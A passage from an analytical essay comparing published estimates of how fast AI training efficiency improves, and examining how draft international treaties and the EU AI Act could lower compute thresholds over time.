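These results are so uneven that the average depends heavily on how it is calculated. The simple mean of the yearly multiples is about 2,500×, almost all of it from the line at 45. Scher averaged the slopes in powers of ten, giving more weight to the scores he trusted more and none to scores of 50 or above. He got 57×, which he rounded to 60× for his title. The median slope gives 16×. Leaving out the line at 45 lowers the weighted average from 57× to about 25×, so the median is the better summary of his data.

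The method has other weaknesses that tend to make progress look faster. It picks the model with the lowest compute estimate each time, so it tends to pick models whose compute has been underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× because of a few wrong entries in the database. The lines for low scores also start too high. Few early, weak models had both a score and a compute estimate, so GPT-4 appears as the first model to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20, although a model trained with less compute probably reached at least the lowest of these scores earlier.

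As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23 and scored higher on the tests. That is an 11-fold saving, equivalent to about 46× a year. This estimate doesn't depend on fitting a trend line. But the newer model is a reasoning model and generated about seven times as much text to complete the index, so some of the compute saved in training is offset by extra compute when the model is used.

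Scher does not accept the 60× figure. Taking other studies into account, he expected catch-up progress of about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, up from his previous assumption of 3×.

### Shah's objections and Scher's replies

Shah, who had tried the line-fitting method himself and put the results in an appendix to his own paper, replied that Scher's estimate was too high. He thought Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had inflated it. Both were reputed to use huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily look efficient by comparison. Shah expected Scher's method to agree with earlier work if those two models were excluded.

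Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong but pointed out that dropping two data points had changed the average considerably. He preferred the median because outliers affect it less.

Part of Shah's objection still holds after the rerun. He argued that catching up with Grok or Llama is different from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and that a single average describes neither. If the designers of a limit start from the compute used by an efficient developer, they have already counted the saving between a wasteful first model and an efficient second one, and they will count it again if they lower the limit at a rate that includes it.

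Shah also thought the spread of the results showed that the method was unreliable. When Scher included models with poor compute estimates, one score gave a yearly factor of more than 10^16. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a smaller but still wide spread, from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but most of his lines were still well above 3×. He also doubted that the paper's main method was any more reliable, since it depends on three families of models. Both criticisms seem fair, and they support a wide interval more than any particular figure inside it.

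Shah and Scher disagreed more about what the benchmarks measure. Shah argued that benchmarks exaggerate catch-up progress for three reasons: developers of newer models tune them more heavily to the tests, test questions leak into training data over time, and newer models are more likely to reason at length before answering. Scher accepted the first two as important limitations. The Rosetta paper offers some evidence that tuning is a modest problem. It found that models scored slightly higher on benchmarks that the leading companies report than on those they don't, but the difference equaled only about two months of progress and wasn't statistically significant.

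Scher replied that reasoning was simply a better method, as the transformer had been. He cited a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and argued that a criminal with a reasonable budget would care much more about whether a model could do a task than about how long it had to reason. Shah answered that present models are far from posing a catastrophic risk, and that running costs matter for the useful work they do now. Scher's view fits harms that need only one success better than harms that need many, where Shah's point about running costs applies.

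By the end, Shah and Scher disagreed less than they had expected. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress, and Scher's best guess was far below the figure in his title.

### Differences between laboratories

Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that all models trained on the same date use equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe and could bias the result. Laboratories know how good their methods are before they decide how much compute or data to use. If that knowledge affects the decision, the equation will overstate or understate the contributions of compute and data.

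The bias can go either way. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the equation attributes some of the benefit of their methods to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If a laboratory with excellent methods can lead the market with a modest amount of data, while weaker rivals use enormous amounts to keep up, the equation shows very little benefit from more data and overestimates algorithmic progress.

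Whitfill found a hint that the second case is closer to the truth. The exponent β measures how quickly a model's error falls as its training data grows, and the estimated rate of progress is another number divided by β. Experiments that keep the algorithms fixed put β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues estimated it at about 0.04. If the higher value is correct, the rate of progress is about one-ninth of their estimate.

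This correction divides the exponent by nine, not the yearly factor itself. A factor of 2.7 a year is a continuous growth rate of about 0.99, and a ninth of that is 0.11, or 1.12× a year. The required compute would then take more than six years to halve instead of 8.4 months, and compute limits would hardly have to change.

Whitfill calls the factor of nine very much a first-pass figure. Ho and colleagues attribute their low β to their dataset covering models of a different scale, and the experiments may differ from their study in many other ways. Whitfill also simulated the problem with the real dates and dataset sizes, assuming a true rate of 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when better methods went with more data, at a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He warns against taking these figures too seriously because they depend on how much he assumes laboratories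 differ.

Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given capability varied by up to 61-fold between developers in their sample. After accounting for these differences, they still found that improvements shared across the industry had raised efficiency 7.5-fold. If that gain covers the whole sample period, from October 2022 to March 2025, it comes to about 2.3× a year. This figure excludes improvements that developers did not share, some of which a violator might also obtain.

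The Rosetta paper is less exposed to Whitfill's objection because it estimates the effect of compute within model families that share the same methods. The objection still applies in part, and Whitfill thinks the general problem affects almost every estimate made from existing models. It affects Scher's lines differently, since they can connect one company's inefficient model to another's efficient one, which makes the difference look like progress over time.

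In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho called the objection potentially devastating to his 2024 paper. He still thinks progress of several times a year is likely, partly because some comparisons need very little statistics. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, released in 2020, but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this implies progress of 2–5× a year. Distillation or tuning to the test may account for some of the gain, but progress of 1.12× a year would reduce the compute needed by less than half over the five years between the two models.

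### The estimates compared

The largest gap in the evidence concerns post-training, the training done after the initial run. Developers publish so little about its compute use that nobody has measured a reliable trend. Epoch AI lists a few rough figures. Anthropic has informally suggested 3× a year, without giving its reasoning, and an analysis by Ho and Berg found that early reasoning models brought about a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. If pre-training and post-training each improved by 3× a year and the gains multiplied, the total would be 9× a year. Ho's own best guess, counting all training compute, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

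Prices provide a rough check. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by 5–10× a year. It estimates an algorithmic gain of about 3× a year after restricting the comparison to open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and allowing for cheaper hardware. These figures concern the cost of running a model, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training one. Scher took the paper as weak evidence for a lower figure than his own.

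*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that result with Ho and colleagues' halving time and with Anthropic head Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4× a year. The three are close, but one measures pre-training, one measures running costs and one is an executive's guess, so their agreement is weaker support for 3× than it looks. Epoch AI also lists a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), with a central value of 3× and a 95% interval from 2× to 40×.

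| Source | Evidence | Method | Efficiency factor per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | Rebuilt models matched to AlexNet | 1.7 | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models, 2012–2023, pre-training | Statistical model | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 (95%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Language models, 2022–2025 | Regression allowing for developer | about 2.3, shared gains only | – |
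| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Language models, mostly pre-training | Statistical model | 3 | 2–40 (95%) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of running open models | Price trend adjusted for hardware | 3 | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Language models to 2025 | Statistical model, main estimate | 6 | 1–50 (across families) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Same | Lines through cheapest models | 10 (median) | 2–400 (across levels) |
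| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Same | Ordinary least squares | 20 | 7–40 (95%) |
| MIRI | Language models, 2023–2025 | Lines through cheapest models | 16 (median), 57 (weighted mean) | 2–30,000 (across levels) |
| MIRI | Same, with earlier studies | Scher's judgement | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI | Earlier studies | Ho's judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The studies in the table share authors and data, so they provide less evidence than they appear to. Ho led two of them and wrote the essay evaluating them, and Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates. An error in those estimates would affect several rows at once.

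Still, the higher figures mostly come from studies that include recent models and at least some gains from later training, which a violator would also have. A factor of 10 to 20 seems a better guide than 3 for catching up with an existing model. The case for such a high rate is weaker for a capability no model has yet reached, because part of the measured gain comes from distillation.

Work published since the middle of 2026 still relies on these estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range from 3× to 60× and cites Ho and Scher. Epoch AI's research page *AI software progress* lists no newer estimate of the rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also takes the rate from existing studies, which he says disagree by an order of magnitude. He simulated whether AI systems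 that do AI research could make progress accelerate without more compute. They did so in 49% of cases, and uncertainty about efficiency progress mattered more than everything else in his model combined. If that acceleration happened, rates measured between 2012 and 2025 would underestimate later progress.

### A forecast for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Starting from this model, Scher and Shah each predicted the minimum training compute needed to score 65 one year later.

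| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13 (4–63) |
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 (2–200) |

Scher had expected Shah's figure to imply much slower progress. Shah added that the index would probably exaggerate catch-up progress as he meant it, so his forecast of the score wasn't quite his estimate of the underlying rate.

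The forecasts have come due, but they can't be scored as written because Artificial Analysis has changed the version of its index, and a score of 65 is no longer equivalent to a 65 in 2025. Even the strongest models were scoring below 60 on the current version at the due date. No model therefore qualifies under a literal reading, however much compute it took, although the best models of 2026 are plainly more capable than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

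Someone could still settle the question by running the original ten benchmarks on efficient models released before the deadline. They could also test DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the current version and look for the model that matches it with the least training compute, but newer tests might favour newer models. Both approaches need a good estimate of each candidate's training compute, including post-training compute, which Epoch AI's figures generally leave out. Scher thought post-training compute was below 10% for most of the models he studied, but it is a much larger share for some reasoning models, and leaving it out would understate the winning model's training compute.

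Even a reliable score might not show whether Shah's or Scher's forecast was more accurate, because any result inside Shah's interval is also inside Scher's. A result above 10^24 FLOP would mean the requirement had fallen less than fourfold in the year, and would be a good reason to return to the older estimates of about 3×.

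## Proposals to lower the threshold over time

In March 2023, *TIME* magazine published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that called for a ceiling on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI system. Governments would lower the ceiling over the following years to make up for more efficient training algorithms, with no exceptions for themselves or their armed forces. Yudkowsky didn't say where the ceiling should start, how fast it should fall or who should decide.

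Later writers have proposed detailed starting values but have said much less about how the limit should fall. None of their proposals has become a treaty, and as of October 2026 no international agreement limiting training compute is in force.

The parties to an agreement could lower its limit in four ways. They could agree in advance on a lower limit for each year. They could adopt a formula that lowers the limit in proportion to measured efficiency gains. They could meet regularly to review the limit and decide on a new one. Or they could give an official emergency powers to cut the limit as soon as a dangerous method appears, and ask governments to confirm the cut afterwards.

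The choice matters most when governments disagree. A timetable or formula keeps lowering the limit unless they agree to stop, while periodic review leaves it unchanged unless they agree to lower it. An unchanged limit lets developers build more capable models as methods improve, so if efficiency triples each year, a year of deadlock under periodic review has the same effect as tripling the limit.

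### Annual review in the 2023 draft treaty

A draft treaty for a global compute cap, also from 2023, would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Developers of systems between that and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security requirements, risk assessments and outside audits. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold. The drafters expected dangerous systems to take less compute over time because of better algorithms and other discoveries, such as new prompting techniques.

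The draft defines algorithmic improvement as any advance in methods that makes systems more capable or reduces the compute, data, time or money needed for an advanced system. However, none of the later articles uses the term, so an improvement doesn't trigger a change in either threshold. The draft also defines "advanced hardware" as chips that developers could use to build systems above the Danger Threshold, and it requires governments to report large concentrations of these chips. Lowering the Danger Threshold would therefore extend the reporting requirement to weaker chips without amending the definition.

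A review would need a voting rule and a method for choosing the new value, and the draft has neither. Under the draft, an international agency would adjust both thresholds, but governments would first have to negotiate and create that agency.

Each cut would also be unusually disruptive, because the draft bans possessing and using systems above the Moratorium Threshold as well as developing them. Under a literal reading, a cut from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP would outlaw every existing model between the two values, including copies people had already downloaded. Governments would be voting to give up models they were using. MIRI's draft agreement limits training instead, so people could keep using older models after a cut. That makes a cut easier to accept, but a late cut would not remove models developers had trained while the limit was too high.

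### The starting values in MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues also start with a ban at 10^24 FLOP. They describe this limit and the others in the draft as best guesses that need more study.

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, and MIRI argues that this uncertainty is a reason for caution. It also thinks the strongest existing models may already be close to some dangerous capabilities, such as doing AI research on their own. It therefore set the ban well below the compute used to train those models. Scher and colleagues expected models trained with 10^24 FLOP and 2025 methods to be safe, and wanted a buffer in case methods improved.

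Much of that buffer could disappear before the agreement takes effect, which MIRI imagined happening one to two years after the proposal. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 3 to 9 at Ho and colleagues' rate of about 3× a year, or by a factor of 10 to 100 at 10× a year. A lawful run of 10^24 FLOP on the first day would then produce a model as good as one that took between 3 × 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, is near the bottom of that range. Scher and colleagues published their draft almost a year ago, so negotiators who adopted its figures today would in effect be setting a looser limit than it proposed.

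MIRI describes the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP and the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP as two separate gambles. Inspectors check that runs between the two limits use only approved techniques, so the first gamble is that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement begins. Nobody checks the methods used in runs below 10^22 FLOP, so the second gamble is that this amount is too little even with methods discovered later in violation of the agreement's restrictions on research. If the checks work, new discoveries will therefore threaten the monitoring threshold before they threaten the ban.

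Scher and colleagues chose 10^22 partly for convenience. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100s, so a hobbyist is unlikely to reach it by accident. Models trained with that much compute have also seemed harmless so far, although Scher and colleagues warn that this could change.

The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models may need to fall soonest. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A developer who starts from a public one needs only enough compute to improve it. DeepSeek-R1's post-training (the training that follows pre-training) took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the limit. If post-training methods became three times as efficient each year, in just under two years a developer could do the same work within the limit.

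A limit can also become looser when developers store numbers in fewer bits. The 2023 draft treaty defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now train models largely with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Lawyers could argue that an 8-bit operation counts as a quarter of a FLOP, or not at all. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher.

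### Who can change the limits

MIRI's draft gives power to an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The Council appoints a Director-General to run a technical body that proposes changes to the thresholds, and any Council member can veto a change. The Council can also admit other powerful countries, but each would have its own veto, which would make the thresholds harder to change.

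All parties to the agreement would attend a review conference every three years, but only the Council could adopt amendments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this interval may be too long. Even if algorithmic efficiency improved by only 3× a year, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall 27-fold between conferences, so the thresholds would have to change in the meantime.

The Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the cluster threshold or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it with the consent of every member. This power suits a discovery like the transformer, because the Director-General can act without waiting for two rival governments to study it.

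### If the United States or China objects

Suppose inspectors learn of a method that cuts the compute needed for training tenfold. The Director-General lowers the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day. Governments must halt any run above the new threshold, including those that inspectors approved a week earlier. China supports the change, but the United States objects because its companies have several such runs under way.

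On day thirty, the cut lapses and the ban's threshold returns to 10^24. The new method still works, and the American companies, having lost a month, can ask the technical body for permission to resume.

The draft is unclear about whether the United States could end the cut sooner. One clause gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, while another keeps an emergency change in force for thirty days. The draft also doesn't forbid the Director-General from issuing the same cut again on day thirty-one. The Council acts by consensus, so the United States couldn't dismiss the Director-General on its own. But it could refuse to approve a second four-year term, and a Director-General who kept renewing a cut over a superpower's objections probably wouldn't stay in office long.

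China has a stronger option because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve every declared run above 10^22 FLOP. It could withhold approval from any new run above 10^23 FLOP, wherever it takes place. The United States could retaliate by blocking Chinese runs, but that would only reduce training further. In practice, the stricter country can set the limit for declared runs anywhere down to 10^22 FLOP.

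Inspectors have no such power over smaller runs, which need no approval, or over clusters that nobody has to declare. Before the discovery, an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would have taken two years to do work equivalent to a run at the original ban threshold, but with the new method it takes 73 days. China may want to lower the monitoring and cluster thresholds tenfold as well, but the United States can veto both changes. The veto does the most damage at these thresholds, which are already the lowest, because China cannot impose the changes through its inspectors.

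China would have few other remedies. The agreement's dispute process leads back to the Council, and to withdraw, China would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. The draft permits sabotage or military force as a last resort against a country that breaks the limits. Training within an outdated limit doesn't break them, so the American veto would also weaken any legal case for using force.

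Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as a strength, because it protects the thresholds from pressure to relax them. It does stop either country from raising a limit on its own. But when efficiency is improving, a country that wants looser rules can get them by vetoing every cut.

The drafters could solve this problem by having an emergency cut stay in force after day thirty until every Council member agreed to end it. One country could then no longer block the cut, and raising the limit would still require consensus. However, a mistaken or biased Director-General could impose severe restrictions with the support of only one government. The United States and China might accept that risk if the agreement capped the size of each emergency cut, but they would give up much more control than under the present draft.

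### How the EU can amend its threshold

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, amend the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP when technical developments make that necessary. The Commission does this by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites the procedure as a model because the Commission can also add benchmarks, and neither change needs the full approval of the European Parliament.

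The European Parliament can still object to a delegated act by a majority of its members, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, can object by a qualified majority. A single government therefore can't stop an amendment. If neither body objects in time, the new threshold takes effect. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, a cut survives only if every member of its own Council approves it.

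It would be hard to copy this arrangement in a treaty between rivals. EU countries already share a legislature and a court, and their threshold only requires a developer to notify the Commission and take precautions. Some companies do unnecessary paperwork if the Commission sets it too low, but if the Director-General in MIRI's draft sets the threshold for a ban too low, whole countries have to stop work they consider safe and may suspect that a rival arranged it.

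An easy procedure for changing the threshold also doesn't guarantee that it will fall. The Commission can use the same power to raise it, as the study for its Joint Research Centre advised.

### Other proposed limits

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would both ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the level in MIRI's draft. Both would also require a license for facilities above a certain computing speed and ban those above a higher one. Koopmanschap and Barten compare these limits with those of Al Ramiah and colleagues and MIRI, but they don't compare the rules for changing them.

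| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Facility banned above | Facility licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training) | 10^22 FLOP | – | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | – | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
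| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less definite than it looks, because they mention 10^25 FLOP as a figure that other proposals often use and as a trigger for closer scrutiny. However, Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so he was well placed to know what his co-authors intended.

Proposals for a ban at 10^24 and at 10^27 differ partly because of disagreement about how much time is left. A government that started at 10^27 and lowered its limit threefold a year would reach 10^24 after 6.3 years, or after three years if it lowered the limit tenfold a year. Someone who thinks present models are far from dangerous may therefore see no need for MIRI's limit of 10^24 now but still expect to need it within the decade.

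The limits on training and on facilities also have to fall together. Under *A Narrow Path*, the largest facility that needs no license would take about 6.3 years to reach the training limit if it ran at half its rated speed. Under *Keep the Future Human*, it would take about seven and a half months, because the facility can be ten times as fast. If governments lowered the training limit a hundredfold and left the facility limit alone, those times would shrink to 23 days and a little over two days, and an operator could exceed the training limit in that time without a licensed facility.

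Scher and colleagues recognise this connection, noting that with an efficiency factor of 3, the size of cluster that inspectors have to monitor must also fall threefold each year. The Director-General can change both thresholds, but the draft doesn't require lowering one when the other is lowered. The drafters suggest that the cluster threshold might eventually have to fall from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents, which would offset less than eight months of progress at 3× a year.

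Some of the draft's other numbers would also need revisiting. It treats chips in separate buildings as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a job together. The speed test is easy to check, but it will catch fewer violators as training needs less communication between chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work from Google DeepMind in which a distributed training method needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth and produced comparable models. Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing, which is harder than measuring the speed of a link.

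The draft also allows only twenty challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of suspicious sites) a year in each country. If the cluster threshold fell, there would be many more possible sites, but the limit would stay at twenty until the Council agreed to raise it.

### Learning from monitored runs

The technical body needs to know how quickly methods are improving before it can propose a new threshold. Scher and colleagues intend it to learn this from the runs it monitors. It can test the models those runs produce and use the results to decide whether the thresholds should change.

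Suppose a new model takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and matches one that took 10^24 the year before. The compute needed for that capability has fallen by at least a factor of five. The technical body can examine the code and data to see where the gain came from, then check whether other developers are getting similar results. It can also retest old models, since a new way of prompting may make them more capable without further training.

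This evidence would be much better than what researchers have now, because inspectors would know the full training compute. They could also give every model the same tests under the same conditions and keep the questions secret so developers couldn't train on them.

The evidence would still tend to understate progress. Monitored runs are allowed to use only approved techniques, so they would mostly reveal gains from better data and better use of familiar methods. Anyone who had secretly found a powerful new algorithm would have good reason to keep it out of a declared run. Honest developers would also have a reason to hold back, because an impressive model could lead to a lower limit for everyone. The technical body could reduce this last problem by fine-tuning the models itself to see what they can do.

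The technical body would also not see training runs below 10^22 FLOP, which developers don't have to report. The 2023 draft treaty would start oversight at 10^21 FLOP, so regulators would see smaller experiments, where new methods often appear first, but they would have to supervise many more developers. Above 10^24 FLOP, the technical body would have only models trained before the agreement or under special exemptions to study, so it would have to extrapolate.

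Even good evidence of this kind covers only catch-up progress, so the technical body would still have to guess how much of the ban's margin remained.

### A formula based on capability tests

Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to proposing a formula. They suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise the threshold, with the power to act quickly. The panel would use a broad set of capability tests to help choose a value, and would adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model had needed.

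They don't give an equation, but the simplest version would be:

new threshold = old threshold × (compute of the new cheapest model ÷ compute of the old cheapest model)

If the cheapest model to reach the reference score took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and a new one took 10^24, a limit of 10^25 would fall to 2.5 × 10^24.

Al Ramiah and colleagues consider tests better suited to adjusting a compute threshold than to deciding directly whether a model is too dangerous, because nobody can write a test for a danger that nobody has foreseen. Tests can measure a change in efficiency by comparing models on a broad range of tasks, which need not include the particular ability that might cause a catastrophe. This approach is sensible, provided that the compute needed for ordinary tasks and the compute needed for dangerous ones fall at similar rates. A method that mainly improved work on viruses, for example, might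 hardly change the general score.

The choice of reference score would also be contentious, because Scher's estimates varied enormously from one score to another. Monitored runs would provide better data, but a government that wanted a higher limit could still argue for a score on which progress looked slow. Even a neutral choice might not last. Artificial Analysis changed its index within a year of Scher and Shah's forecasts, and a treaty tied to that index would have needed a new reference score before its first annual adjustment.

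Before a formula could work without further votes, negotiators would also have to decide whether a distilled model counts, how much compute a model may use to answer each question, whether the threshold can rise again after a measurement error, and how to replace tests once models reach the top score. Al Ramiah and colleagues leave these questions for further research and recommend a substantial safety margin until tests become more reliable.

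A margin would be necessary even with perfect tests, because the formula can account for a more efficient model only after somebody has trained it. By then the developer knows the method, and others may too. When the panel lowers the threshold sharply, it also reveals that a more efficient method exists, which could encourage violators to look for it.

### A timetable with dates and values

A fixed timetable would be the simplest of the four mechanisms to write, but neither draft treaty contains one for its compute limits, and Al Ramiah and colleagues do not propose one. Yudkowsky's ceiling might have worked this way, but he gave no dates or values. With an annual efficiency factor of 3, the threshold for a ban would fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. Companies could plan for each reduction, and no government could prevent one simply by refusing to vote.

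The rate is difficult to choose. If negotiators assumed 3× a year and the true figure was 10×, the limit would be 37 times too high after three years. If they made the opposite mistake, it would be 37 times too low and would stop a lot of harmless work. The published estimates are too far apart to rule out either error. An agreement that successfully restricted research would also change the rate on which its timetable was based.

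In Scher and colleagues' proposal, only the registration of existing clusters has a dated timetable for moving to smaller sizes. Authorities would be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would have two years to find the rest, down to 16 H100-equivalents. This schedule is based on inspectors' ability to find smaller facilities and does not account for algorithmic progress. It also allows more time than the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register and consolidate every cluster above the threshold.

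The extra time could be a drawback. If algorithmic efficiency still tripled each year, a cluster of 16 H100s at the end of those two years could do in 81 days what would have taken it two years at the start. The drafters mention a different drawback, that registering clusters in stages would give governments more opportunities to hide chips.

A timetable would be easier to accept if governments could exempt safe work as the limit fell. MIRI's draft lets the technical body exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and exempt runs can exceed the limit above which training is otherwise banned. Each exemption can be vetoed in the same way as a change in the threshold. If the limit fell low enough, companies would need exemptions for much of their ordinary work, and the United States and China could trade approvals for unrelated concessions.

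The best design would probably lower the limit each year by default, at a rate the parties had agreed at the start. Reviews based on monitored runs could speed up or slow down the fall, and the Director-General could act between reviews if somebody discovered a much better method. If the parties later deadlocked, the limit would keep falling at the agreed rate. But governments would have to settle that rate before signing, and those most inclined to veto later cuts would have good reason to hold out for a slow one.

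## Whether an agreement could slow algorithmic progress

Published estimates of algorithmic progress may be a poor guide to the rate under an agreement, because they come from years when developers kept increasing their compute and anyone could work on better methods. MIRI's draft agreement would stop the largest runs from growing and outlaw much of the research, so annual efficiency gains might fall well below a factor of 3. The size of the drop would depend on where past gains came from.

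### The sources of past gains

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues calculated for the years up to 2023. They began with ablation experiments on a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapping one part of the model for an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

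Few of the swaps mattered much. A newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44× gain, and a better optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters during training) gave 1.67×. No single change to the transformer reached 2×. The gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, they would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, a common type of language model before 2017, but the measured difference was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues then included improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, using figures from other studies. This raised the total to about 76×, still far below 22,000×.

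They suspected that some inventions save more compute in larger runs. To check, they trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and fitted a formula to each type:

loss = E + A/C^α

C is training compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and a larger α means that loss falls faster as compute grows. The measured α was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. At equal loss, the transformer's advantage is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the compute the transformer uses, so every tenfold increase in compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger. This makes the transformer a *scale-dependent improvement*, a method whose efficiency gain grows with the amount of training compute. Later refinements to the transformer do not appear to be scale-dependent in these experiments, because a 2017-style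 transformer had an α of 0.089, almost the same as the modern one.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent improvement, Chinchilla rebalancing. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase training data as fast as model size. Using a formula, without training any models, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that this change gives a gain of about 1.2× at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18× at 10^24. They assumed that developers had followed the 2020 advice, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

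These results give a total gain of 3,360× when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 352×, rebalancing for 3.7× and everything else for about 2.6×. The first two improvements depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms.

That is a very long extrapolation. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho notes that the first version of the paper, from November 2025, used runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to infer gains at 10^23 FLOP, five orders of magnitude higher. It estimated a gain of more than 20,000×. The revised version stops at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, still at least four orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If the difference between the two values of α were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, even with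 the curves fixed to the measured results at 10^16 FLOP.

The transformer's share in particular may be too high. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that similar effort might have made LSTMs scale better. Even the top of Ho and colleagues' confidence interval for the transformer was only 45.7×. I would trust the direction of Gundlach and colleagues' result much more than its size. But even the range from 485× to 35,860× is only 1.8× to 2.6× a year over eleven years.

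### Progress under a compute cap

Once invented, a scale-dependent method keeps producing what looks like progress for as long as developers keep increasing their compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of identically designed modern models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but show no progress when compared with ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient. A cap on compute would end this kind of efficiency growth without anyone restricting research.

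Scale dependence would also make it harder to reproduce a capability in ever smaller runs. A violator trying to do with 10^22 FLOP what used to take 10^24 would get less help from a method whose advantage grows with compute. If the method scaled like the transformer, its advantage at 10^22 FLOP would be about a sixth of that at 10^24. The efficiency factor would then tend to decline as the threshold fell.

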